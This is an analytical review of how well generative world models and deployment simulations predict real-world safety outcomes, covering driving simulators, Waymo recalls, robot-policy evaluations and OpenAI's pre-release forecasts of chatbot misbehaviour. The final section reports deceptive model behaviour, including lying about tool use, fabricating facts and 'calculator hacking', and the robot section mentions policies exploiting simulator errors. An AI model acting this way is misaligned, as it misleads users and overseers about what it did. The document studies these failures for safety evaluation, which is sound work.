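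They also call the gap between a generative simulator and reality "immeasurable", because the simulator produces futures that nobody recorded. That is too strong, since Waabi's method measures the gap for recorded drives. Hand-built simulators have the same limitation, because nobody has recordings of their invented scenarios either. Their advantage is that engineers can check their parts separately.

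In July 2026 Oefinger and colleagues proposed five levels for generative simulators. A simulator has to satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What the simulator can claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible | Scores for visual quality and stability over time |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Tests showing that the video changes with the commanded action |
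| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated run length | Declared limits, checks against real behaviour inside them, and a detector that refuses anything outside |
| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell a simulator failure from a policy failure | Known signs of simulator failure, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, policies that do well in simulation do well in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

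The first two levels do not establish whether a verdict is right. A verdict first has some validity at L2 and counts as evidence of safety only at L4.

L3 addresses the difficulty of telling whether the agent or the simulator caused a failure. Suppose a simulated car hits a cyclist. The agent may have braked too late, or the generator may have put the cyclist in the road half a second before the impact. In the second case the crash is a false alarm, and retraining the agent to avoid it would teach the agent to cope with a fault in the simulator. Oefinger and colleagues suggest calibrating the procedure on real failures, such as cases where a safety driver had to take over.

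The evidence at L4 is weaker than the name suggests, because the correlation can be perfect even if every agent fails three times as often on the road as in the simulator. L4 would therefore support ranking agents within the declared limits, but a board that wanted to cap the failure rate would still need a bound on false clearances.

### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), two driving simulators with public weights. Vista generates video a clip at a time, while Epona generates it frame by frame. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. For each clip, the simulator had to generate video of the view from a car following a commanded path.

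For L0, the main measure is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A neural network converts every clip into a list of numbers that describes its appearance and motion. The tester calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists, once for real clips and once for generated ones, and combines them:

FVD = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

The distance is zero if the two collections have the same mean and covariance, so lower is better. A "content-debiased" version uses features that respond more to motion and less to how single frames look. A third measure compares the cars' paths instead of the video.

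All of these compare one collection with another, so none of them measures whether a particular clip matches its command. If left and right turns were equally common, a simulator could turn the wrong way on every left or right command and still get a good score.

For L1, the researchers used an existing model, the ACT-Estimator, to infer from each video which manoeuvre the car made and what path it took. They calculated how often the manoeuvre matched the command, and the average distance between the commanded path and the path in the video. They also counted the clips in which the car finished within 3 m of where it should have been. A further measure allows one path to stretch in time before the comparison, so a correct but slightly late turn doesn't count as a large error. Vista scored 97.3 on this measure and Epona scored 41.5, where lower is better.

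| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video distance (lower is better) | **151.3** | 159.4 |
| Content-debiased video distance (lower is better) | **51.6** | 86.1 |
| Distance between collections of paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | **2.59** |
| Share of commands carried out (chance is 0.125) | 0.33 | **0.54** |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | **2.35 m** |
| Share of clips ending within 3 m of the target | 0.08 | **0.28** |
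| Longest run with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | **3.2 s** |

Vista scores better on video quality, while Epona follows an agent's commands more accurately. Vista's lead in the standard video distance is only about 5% and might disappear with a different sample of clips, but its lead in the content-debiased version is much larger. Epona's lead in following commands is too large to be chance with 400 clips each. Two simulators are too few to show how often video quality and command-following differ, but they are enough to show that a board can't infer one from the other.

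Vista and Epona both pass L1, which requires only that they carry out commands significantly more often than chance. Vista passed even though the estimator found the wrong manoeuvre in two thirds of its clips. Epona was almost perfect on curves and at constant speed, but both simulators were poor at starting and stopping, which decide most encounters at a crossing. If an agent tells the car to move off too early and the simulated car stays where it is, the pedestrian is safe in the video and the agent passes.

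The last row of the table is the researchers' measure for L2. They averaged the error of each generated path up to a given time, then found the longest time at which the mean over all 400 clips was still within 1.8 m. They chose 1.8 m, half the width of a US lane, so that the car would stay in its own lane.

The limit doesn't guarantee that, because it applies to the average error over the run, and the error is larger at the end than at the beginning. The researchers report that the average grows roughly in proportion to time, by about 1.06 m per second for Vista and 0.53 m for Epona. If an average grows that way, the error at the final moment is about twice the average. After 3.2 seconds, Epona's simulated car is therefore typically about 3.4 m from where it should be, which is nearly a full lane's width, although some of that may be along the road instead of across it. A run of 3.2 seconds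 is also short, since a car braking at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about five and a half seconds to stop.

The results also can't establish L2, because the researchers compared the video with the commanded path rather than with a real car's motion. A car skidding on ice doesn't go where it is steered, so a simulator that always followed the commanded path would score perfectly and clear an agent that would skid off the road. Oefinger and colleagues did not check the simulators against measured physics or test whether they could refuse unfamiliar inputs, and L2 requires both. They say more computing power wouldn't take the simulators to L3 or L4 either, since those levels need records of real failures and real runs to compare with the simulated ones.

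On real clips, the estimator was off by 0.77 m on average and classified about 94% of manoeuvres correctly. This error is unlikely to account for the difference of more than 2 m between Vista and Epona, but a bias that appears only in generated video would be hard to spot. The comparison wasn't quite symmetrical, because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated the Epona videos themselves, using an adapter that had to fill in the car's heading. The models also differ in design, training data and size, so the test doesn't show why Epona follows commands better.

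Oefinger and colleagues don't know whether their five levels are sufficient together or in the right order. There is some reason to doubt the order, because if a driving policy works from the positions and speeds of other vehicles, a simulator could predict those well and still fail L0 on its images. The lack of a standard way to declare and enforce a simulator's limits delays L2, and a shortage of real failure data delays L3. Failure data also don't transfer well between fields, so records of cars leaving their lanes won't help test robot arms.

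### Evidence on whether verdicts transfer

The wider research on driving simulation helps less with L4 than its volume suggests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies, found among 4,195 publications, that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. About 94% of them report some form of measurement or validation, but often of something other than the verdict.

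The review sorts the measures into families: how well the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Only 61 of the 235 studies, about a quarter, used measures from more than one family. A study limited to sensor data might show that software finds as many pedestrians in simulated images as in real ones, but not whether the car then stops in time. Even with several measures, researchers still have to show which discrepancies change a verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the coverage they found does not establish this.

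Most of the studies (76%) try to make simulation more realistic, mainly in traffic scenarios, the behaviour of other road users and perception. This may well improve the simulators, but a developer who makes simulated pedestrians more lifelike has no evidence that this reduces false clearances until someone compares outcomes.

Earlier studies that did compare outcomes found only partial agreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on a physical platform, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Some physical tests use small model cars, which are cheap to crash but don't establish what a full-size car would do. The review covers only peer-reviewed work that was in the database by early May 2026, so it probably misses much recent research on generative simulators.

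### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Failures on public roads are the other possible source of evidence, and Waymo reported several in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report.

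Two months earlier, the company had shown a simulated cul-de-sac under floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Waymo's filing does not mention simulation, so it doesn't show that the simulator failed. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a fast road. The case does illustrate why realistic scenery is not enough. The real car detected the water but made the mistake of continuing to drive. A simulated test would catch that mistake only if the simulator predicted what deep water does to a moving car, or if the scoring rule counted entering the water as a failure.

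The construction-zone recall involved more incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo attributed the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and stopped or restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software. By 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update, which was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down inside them.

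The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, saying that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles, but it had no permanent fix at the end of November. A separate recall, filed the same day, covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected.

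These events show that Waymo's pre-release checks, taken together, let through software that drove into closed lanes, and that the June update did not end the problem. They don't show what role the simulator played. Waymo says it tests improvements in simulation before they reach the road. If it did so in June, the update presumably did well on simulated construction zones. The simulator may have wrongly shown the software handling closures like the ones the cars later met, or the tests may not have included such closures. Waymo may also have known about a remaining risk and accepted it, or introduced a new fault in a later version of the software, to which the June test results would not apply. The 11 incidents don't give a failure rate either, because Waymo's filings don't include the number of closures its cars handled correctly.

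Waymo could narrow this down by rebuilding the 11 autumn incidents from its logs and running the same software through them in the simulator. If the simulated cars also entered the closed lanes, the simulator can expose the fault and the earlier tests lacked the right cases. If they stayed out, the simulator would have cleared the software in cases where it failed on the road. The test would measure the share of these known failures that the simulator misses. This is some of the failure data that L3 needs, and a regulator could ask for it. To get a false-clearance rate, Waymo would also have to run closures that its cars handled correctly, in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

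## Robot policies tested inside generated video

Robot arms are easier to check than cars, because an arm that drops an object hurts nobody and can soon try again. Researchers can run the same policy from the same starting point hundreds of times, both in a simulator and on a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with eight versions of one policy, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials.

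The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It controls an ALOHA 2, a pair of robot arms mounted at a table. The simulator is a modified version of Veo 2, a Google model that generates video from written descriptions.

### From arm movements to video

The researchers trained Veo further on a large collection of robot recordings so that it would respond to robot commands. The modified model takes an image of the scene and a sequence of commanded robot poses, and generates the images that should accompany those poses. The poses already determine where the arms go, so the difficult part is predicting what happens to the objects the arms touch. The model generates four camera views side by side (from above, from the side and from each wrist), which helps when one camera can't see an object.

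A test starts from a real image from each camera and then runs in a closed loop, where the policy plans each short stretch of movement from the generated images. The episode ends after eight seconds, and a person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The researchers prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction for ordinary conditions. The tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language.

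They also wanted to test scenes unlike those in the training data without building each one first. An image-editing model changed the overhead picture according to a written description, for instance by adding a pink brush to a table with a banana on it. A second modified version of Veo then generated the matching views from the other three cameras, and the researchers changed the robot's instruction where necessary. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as a new background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large one as a distraction, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. To check the predictions, they recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could and tested five of the policies in them.

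### The right order and the wrong rates

In ordinary conditions, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. For the best policy, it also predicted which changes would lower the success rate most. Soft toys had the least effect, a new background had more, and an unfamiliar object had the most. Across the four kinds of change, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, but four is too few for a precise estimate. The simulator also compared different policies well when the background changed or a toy appeared. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was less difference to detect.

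But the simulated success rates were too low, both in ordinary conditions and across the altered scenes. This is compatible with a perfect ranking, as four invented policies show:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 35% |
| D | 60% | 30% |

The simulated success rates put the policies in the right order and have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real rates, but they are off by 37.5 percentage points on average. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so halving every simulated rate or subtracting ten points from each doesn't change it. Calibration, the agreement between simulated and real rates, needs a separate check.

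Choromanski and colleagues also use mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and these differences are averaged over all policies. In the table the result is zero. If the simulator swapped B and C, those two would contribute 0.10 each and the others nothing, for an average of 0.05. When applied to the kinds of scene change instead of policies, the measure was 0.06 for the best Gemini policy, so any misordering involved conditions with similar real success rates.

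These results support the weakest of the three claims a safety board might want to make, that one agent is better than another, but only when the difference is large enough to measure. If each policy attempted each of the 80 combinations once, chance alone could move a real success rate near 50% by about 11 points either way. The eight policies are also variants of the same model, and the simulator might be worse at ranking a policy that behaves differently.

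The results don't support a claim about the failure rate, because the simulated rates are inaccurate. They don't support an upper limit on it either, because a simulator that shows too many failures overall can still pass a policy in many scenes where it really fails. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 real scenes and in 60 of the same scenes in the simulator. All 20 real failures could be among the 60 simulated successes, and then a third of the passes would be wrong. The researchers could count such cases from the paired scenes in the DeepMind study, but they report correlations and rankings instead.

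### Looking for dangerous behaviour

The researchers also used the simulator to search for unsafe actions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped select scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request, so testers had to watch the robot's actions to judge its safety. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the policy closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, they saw the same unsafe behaviour.

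Finding dangerous actions to check in real trials is a good use for a poorly calibrated simulator, because once a real trial confirms the danger, the finding no longer depends on the simulator. The company can then fix the policy and repeat the trial.

A search that finds no danger is much weaker evidence. The real trials described in the paper repeated scenes where the simulator had already shown danger, so they could reveal false alarms but not dangers the simulator missed. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and show an example in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. Many household hazards involve this kind of contact. Eight seconds is also too short to show dangers that develop later in a task, and the researchers describe consistent episodes of a minute or more as a goal for future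 work.

### Whether simulated failures are the real failures

A simulator that gets a policy's success rate right may still show the policy failing for the wrong reasons. In October, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for this problem in *WorldFailBench*. They ran each policy from matching starting conditions in the world model and in a reference environment, then compared the failures.

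Most of their reference runs came from conventional physics simulators. They collected 5,000 in RoboTwin, which simulates two-armed robots, and 1,500 in LIBERO, which simulates a single arm. Only 400 used a real robot, a G1 humanoid that swept up trash and collected clothes.

The benchmark sorts failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right thing but does it badly, for example by dropping a cloth on the way to the basket. The researchers calculate each type's share of all runs, including successful ones, in both the world model and the reference, then average the absolute differences for the two types. Suppose a policy has planning failures in 10% of reference runs and execution failures in 30%, while the world model shows 30% and 10%. Both give a total failure rate of 40%,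 but the error in failure types is 20 percentage points.

They also record the stage at which a run goes wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. For each RoboTwin task, they calculate how well the world model reproduces the differences between five policies, and average the correlations over 20 tasks. The first row of the table compares RoboTwin with a second run of itself.

| Test environment | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Average error in failure types |
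|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, repeated | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 points |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 points |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 points |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 points |

DW05 is clearly the best model for comparing policies by success rate, but it shows almost nothing about where one policy fails more often than another. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, since the repeated RoboTwin runs agree closely on both measures. The other six models are poor even at comparing success rates.

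In one task, the robot has to arrange three blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of the reference runs and failed to place a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, those figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on the videos would try to improve the policy's placement, although its main problem is grasping the smallest block.

A tester also needs to know how far conditions can change before a policy stops working. The researchers moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step in the physics simulator. In RoboTwin, they selected 60 pairs of neighbouring steps where the success rate differed by at least 30 points. They then ran the policy another ten times at each step, so that lucky or unlucky runs in the search wouldn't count toward the final comparison. Finally, they tested the policy on the same pairs in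 every world model.

The best world model for each kind of change correctly predicted which of the two conditions was worse in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for rotation and 75.8% for size. For rotation, the other six models were right less than half the time, partly because a prediction of no difference counted as wrong. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model underestimated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

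A company that used a simulator to set an agent's permitted operating conditions, and saw a fall of only 20 points there, might reasonably allow the bottle to be at −80°, where the policy always fails.

The 95.2% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. They looked for sharp changes, and any error on a 100-point change is an underestimate. An underestimate also doesn't always mean that the simulator is too optimistic. In a LIBERO task, turning a book from 40° to 50° reduced the reference success rate from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted that the policy would always fail at both angles.

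On the real G1 robot, the average error in failure types ranged from 9 to 24 points, somewhat better than in RoboTwin, though the tasks and policies were different. A2World reproduced the differences between policies moderately well for sweeping (correlation 0.51) but not for collecting clothes (−0.21). Both correlations are rough because each is based on only four policies. The researchers didn't test failure boundaries on the real robot, so their strongest results measure how well a learned simulator agrees with a physics simulator, which has errors of its own.

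Agreement on success rates therefore does not ensure agreement on the reasons for failure or the conditions that cause it. Zhang and colleagues adapted all seven models using expert demonstrations, which may have contributed to the problem because such demonstrations rarely include failures such as dropped objects.

### Invented successes

Generated video sometimes shows a mug rising with a robot's gripper after the gripper has closed beside it, when a real mug would stay on the table. Most robot recordings show people completing tasks successfully, so a model learns that objects rise when grippers do, and its errors are concentrated in situations the logs rarely cover. In a safety test, these false successes can clear a policy that would fail on a real robot.

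The Veo results show that not every video simulator is too optimistic overall. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of the error separately for each step of four tasks: putting a banana into a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. The error is the simulated success rate minus the real one, so a positive error means the simulator is too optimistic. Two of the three models tested from a public competition tended to overestimate success, while the paper's own model, GigaWorld-1, stayed closer to the real rates. Measuring each step separately is useful because a simulator that overestimates success at grasping and underestimates it at placing could otherwise look accurate.

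The benchmark behind the study contains 2,989 real recordings from eight tasks. A policy controls the robot in about half of them (roughly 1,500), and a person controls it in the rest. The paper's much larger figure, 324,000, is the number of short simulated segments, 20 to 30 of which make up one full attempt at a task.

Ma and colleagues also report that GigaWorld-1 improves "evaluator-alignment metrics" by 14.9% over a strong baseline. That figure is based on the average of six measures of the generated video, such as image quality and how well the arm follows its intended path, not on how well GigaWorld-1 predicts success. Across the competition entries, they found that one of the six measures had a correlation of 0.88 with human scores for whether the simulation got the outcome right, but another had a correlation of only 0.11. A steady background, which isn't among the six, had a correlation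 of −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background.

Automatic scoring has a similar problem. The researchers trained a language model that can watch video to replace human judges, using a scale from 0 to 3. It gave the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, and was within one point for 99.2%. But a score of 2 means the right outcome with flawed video, while a score of 1 means the wrong outcome with good video. Confusing these two scores is only a one-point error, but it reverses the judgement that matters most to a tester, which is whether the outcome was right.

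### Penalising impossible videos

Training the video model on actions that should fail can reduce invented successes. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) did this without collecting new robot recordings. The researchers took a recorded arm movement, shifted its end point so that the gripper might miss, and had the model generate the result. No real video of the altered movement exists, but people can still spot defects, such as an object floating upward untouched. The researchers collected human judgements of such defects, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its scores to train the video model by reinforcement learning.

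In a test on 160 altered movements, three people judged each video. The share of videos with an implausible interaction between the robot and an object fell from 48.1% before this training to 6.25% after it. The arm followed its commands about equally well both times, which shows that a model can show a robot moving correctly and still get the consequences wrong.

To see whether this would help in testing policies, Li and colleagues used 240 runs by four policies in RoboTwin. They compared DreamTrue with an existing world model, Ctrl-World:

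| Result | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Successes shown as successes | 83 | 85 |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Failures shown as failures | 118 | 132 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |

The average error compares success rates across 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten runs in each. DreamTrue's error is 45% lower than Ctrl-World's, but the two models differ in more than the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The comparison also includes no real trials. The 7.08 points measure disagreement with RoboTwin, and DreamTrue was trained partly on recordings from RoboTwin.

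DreamTrue shows 97 successes, of which 12 are false. This false-clearance rate of about 12% is half of Ctrl-World's 24% but still far too high for a safety limit. DreamTrue's overall success rate of 40.4% nearly matches RoboTwin's 40.0% because the 12 false successes almost cancel out the 11 real successes it failed to show. A board that saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect these errors.

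The DreamTrue test was also open-loop, which made it easier because the policies had already chosen their actions in RoboTwin and the world models only had to generate video of the results. In this test, Ctrl-World's success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with RoboTwin's. In WorldFailBench, where the policies reacted to the generated images, the correlation was 0.17. The open-loop design may help explain the difference, but the studies also used different tasks and policies, and calculated the correlation differently. The DreamTrue figure pools several tasks, so a model can score well partly because its success rates are lower on harder tasks. WorldFailBench compares policies within each task, which is closer to what someone choosing between two policies needs. A board should therefore ask how a developer obtained a correlation before relying on it.

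Penalising visible defects relies on a scoring model that has only the video as input. Li and colleagues warn that this model may reward an outcome that looks right but is physically wrong, especially when something blocks the view. Such training could also make the remaining errors harder to notice, since it removes the floating objects that would have alerted testers.

### Letting the robot play

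In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the data instead. In their system, reported in March, a robot collects its own recordings, running unattended for up to eight hours at a time. An AI model generates a task based on what is on the table, such as stacking a block or moving a carrot, and a robot policy attempts it. The prompts deliberately include unusual wording, which makes the policy behave less predictably. It misses, drops and knocks over objects much more often than a person demonstrating the task would. When an object gets too close to the edge of the table, the first model generates an instruction for the robot to bring it back.

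With six hours of recordings from each source, a model trained on robot play predicted missed grasps better than one trained on human demonstrations, with about 18% less error on a standard visual measure. For successful actions the difference was only about 2%, as one would expect if demonstrations already cover success well. The most common error in models trained on human demonstrations was showing a success that hadn't happened.

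The full PlayWorld model used 30 hours of play. To test it, the researchers trained 18 policies of very different quality and ran each one 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the simulator. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. The mix of failures in the simulator also broadly matched the real mix for several policies they examined in detail, which is encouraging after the WorldFailBench results.

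The correlation is still mainly evidence that the simulator can rank policies. When a real success rate near 50% is measured over 20 trials, chance can shift the result by about 22 points in either direction, so the experiment can't establish whether the simulator is accurate to within a few points for any one policy. The policies also vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation would probably be lower for 18 policies of similar quality, such as successive versions of a product.

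More varied data did not always help. The model trained on recordings of people moving the arm to play freely with the objects was the worst at predicting policy success and often produced blurred video. Yin and colleagues suggest that people moved the arm too differently from the policies under test. Recordings of a robot policy, by contrast, contain the kinds of mistakes that other robot policies make.

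The researchers then trained policies inside the simulators. A policy trained in the play-based simulator did much better on the real robot, including from starting positions it hadn't been trained on. In the simulator based on demonstrations, training became unstable as the policy learned to exploit failures that the simulator wrongly counted as progress, and its real success rate fell. PlayWorld reduces this problem, but its video can still show invented events, and errors can still build up over long runs. It has been tested only in a laboratory, with toys, blocks and towels that a robot can safely drop over and over.

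## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

A company can test an unreleased chatbot without exposing customers to it by replaying records of what they asked earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers work at OpenAI, which calls the method deployment simulation and uses it alongside its other checks before a release.

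For chatbots, the method avoids most of the difficulties of a learned simulator. A lie or an abusive remark is a failure whatever the user does next, so the tester can take a realistic situation from the logs and judge the new model's reply without predicting its consequences. A coding agent is harder to test this way, because its next step depends on what its last command did.

### From old conversations to a forecast

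The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in service. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
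4. **Freeze.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the language model that grades the replies. The share of replies that it flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the user never reacts to that reply. If the new model encourages lonely people to depend on it, the effect may take many exchanges to build up, but the simulation would show only single replies to conversations that the old model had shaped. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Stopping after one reply also avoids the errors that can accumulate over a long simulated run.

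Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half the lies, the forecast and the observed rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

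The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the test environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The published results use the April forecasts, which came after the release but were still blind, because none of the researchers saw the real outcomes until the next day.

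### Direction of change and size of the rate

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual evidence comes from "challenging prompts", real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers could compare these prompts with deployment simulation in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

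Part of the gap in the 13 cases comes from extremism. None of the models produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so those prompts predicted no change in all three extremism cases, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was still right more often than the challenging prompts, nine times to seven, but ten cases are too few to be sure of the advantage. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind test of GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two.

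Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. As in the robot studies, a high correlation doesn't mean that the forecast rates are right. It is also easy to achieve here, because the rates range from about one to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. A method can achieve it just by predicting that extremist content is rarer than invented facts.

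Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one would achieve that too, so the researchers used it as a baseline. To compare the methods, they used a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, then

penalty = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The penalty is lowest when *p* equals the observed rate. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation had a lower penalty than assuming that nothing would change. Its average penalty was slightly higher, however, so it had no overall advantage.

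These five categories show how varied the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

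Lies about tools tripled. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, while a forecast based on the previous rate would have missed it. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results nearly cancel in the average penalty, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

Deployment simulation gave a better forecast than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't use this difference to decide which method to trust, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

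Directions may be easier to predict than rates because the researchers get them by comparing simulated rates for the two models, so an error that affects both equally cancels. For harassment, the simulated rate fell slightly, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that drop to the real previous rate of 56.0 would have given a forecast of about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. The same adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse.

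The comparison with the previous rate also shows why it matters that outsiders can check the numbers. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the previous-rate method look worse. With the wrong figure, deployment simulation had the better average penalty, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. After the researchers corrected the error, the previous-rate method had the better average.

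### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of that model and found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew was there.

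For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, 21 times as many. In the roughly 700,000 conversations it checked, those rates correspond to about 12 and 250 cases. The previous rate was 11.0, so a safety board using the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by 85%, but it tripled.

The miss is too large for chance to explain. The sample from GPT-5.2's deployment contained about 200,000 conversations, so the forecast probably depends on three or four flagged replies. With so few, the simulated rate could plausibly have been as high as 5 per 100,000, but that is still a seventh of the real rate.

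That leaves two possible causes: people may have had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or the test environment may have differed from the real service. To separate them, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the test environment again after its release, this time on openings from its own real conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / observed rate = (forecast / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / observed rate).

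In the first ratio on the right, the model and the test environment are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment and only the environment differs. The two errors partly cancel when one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

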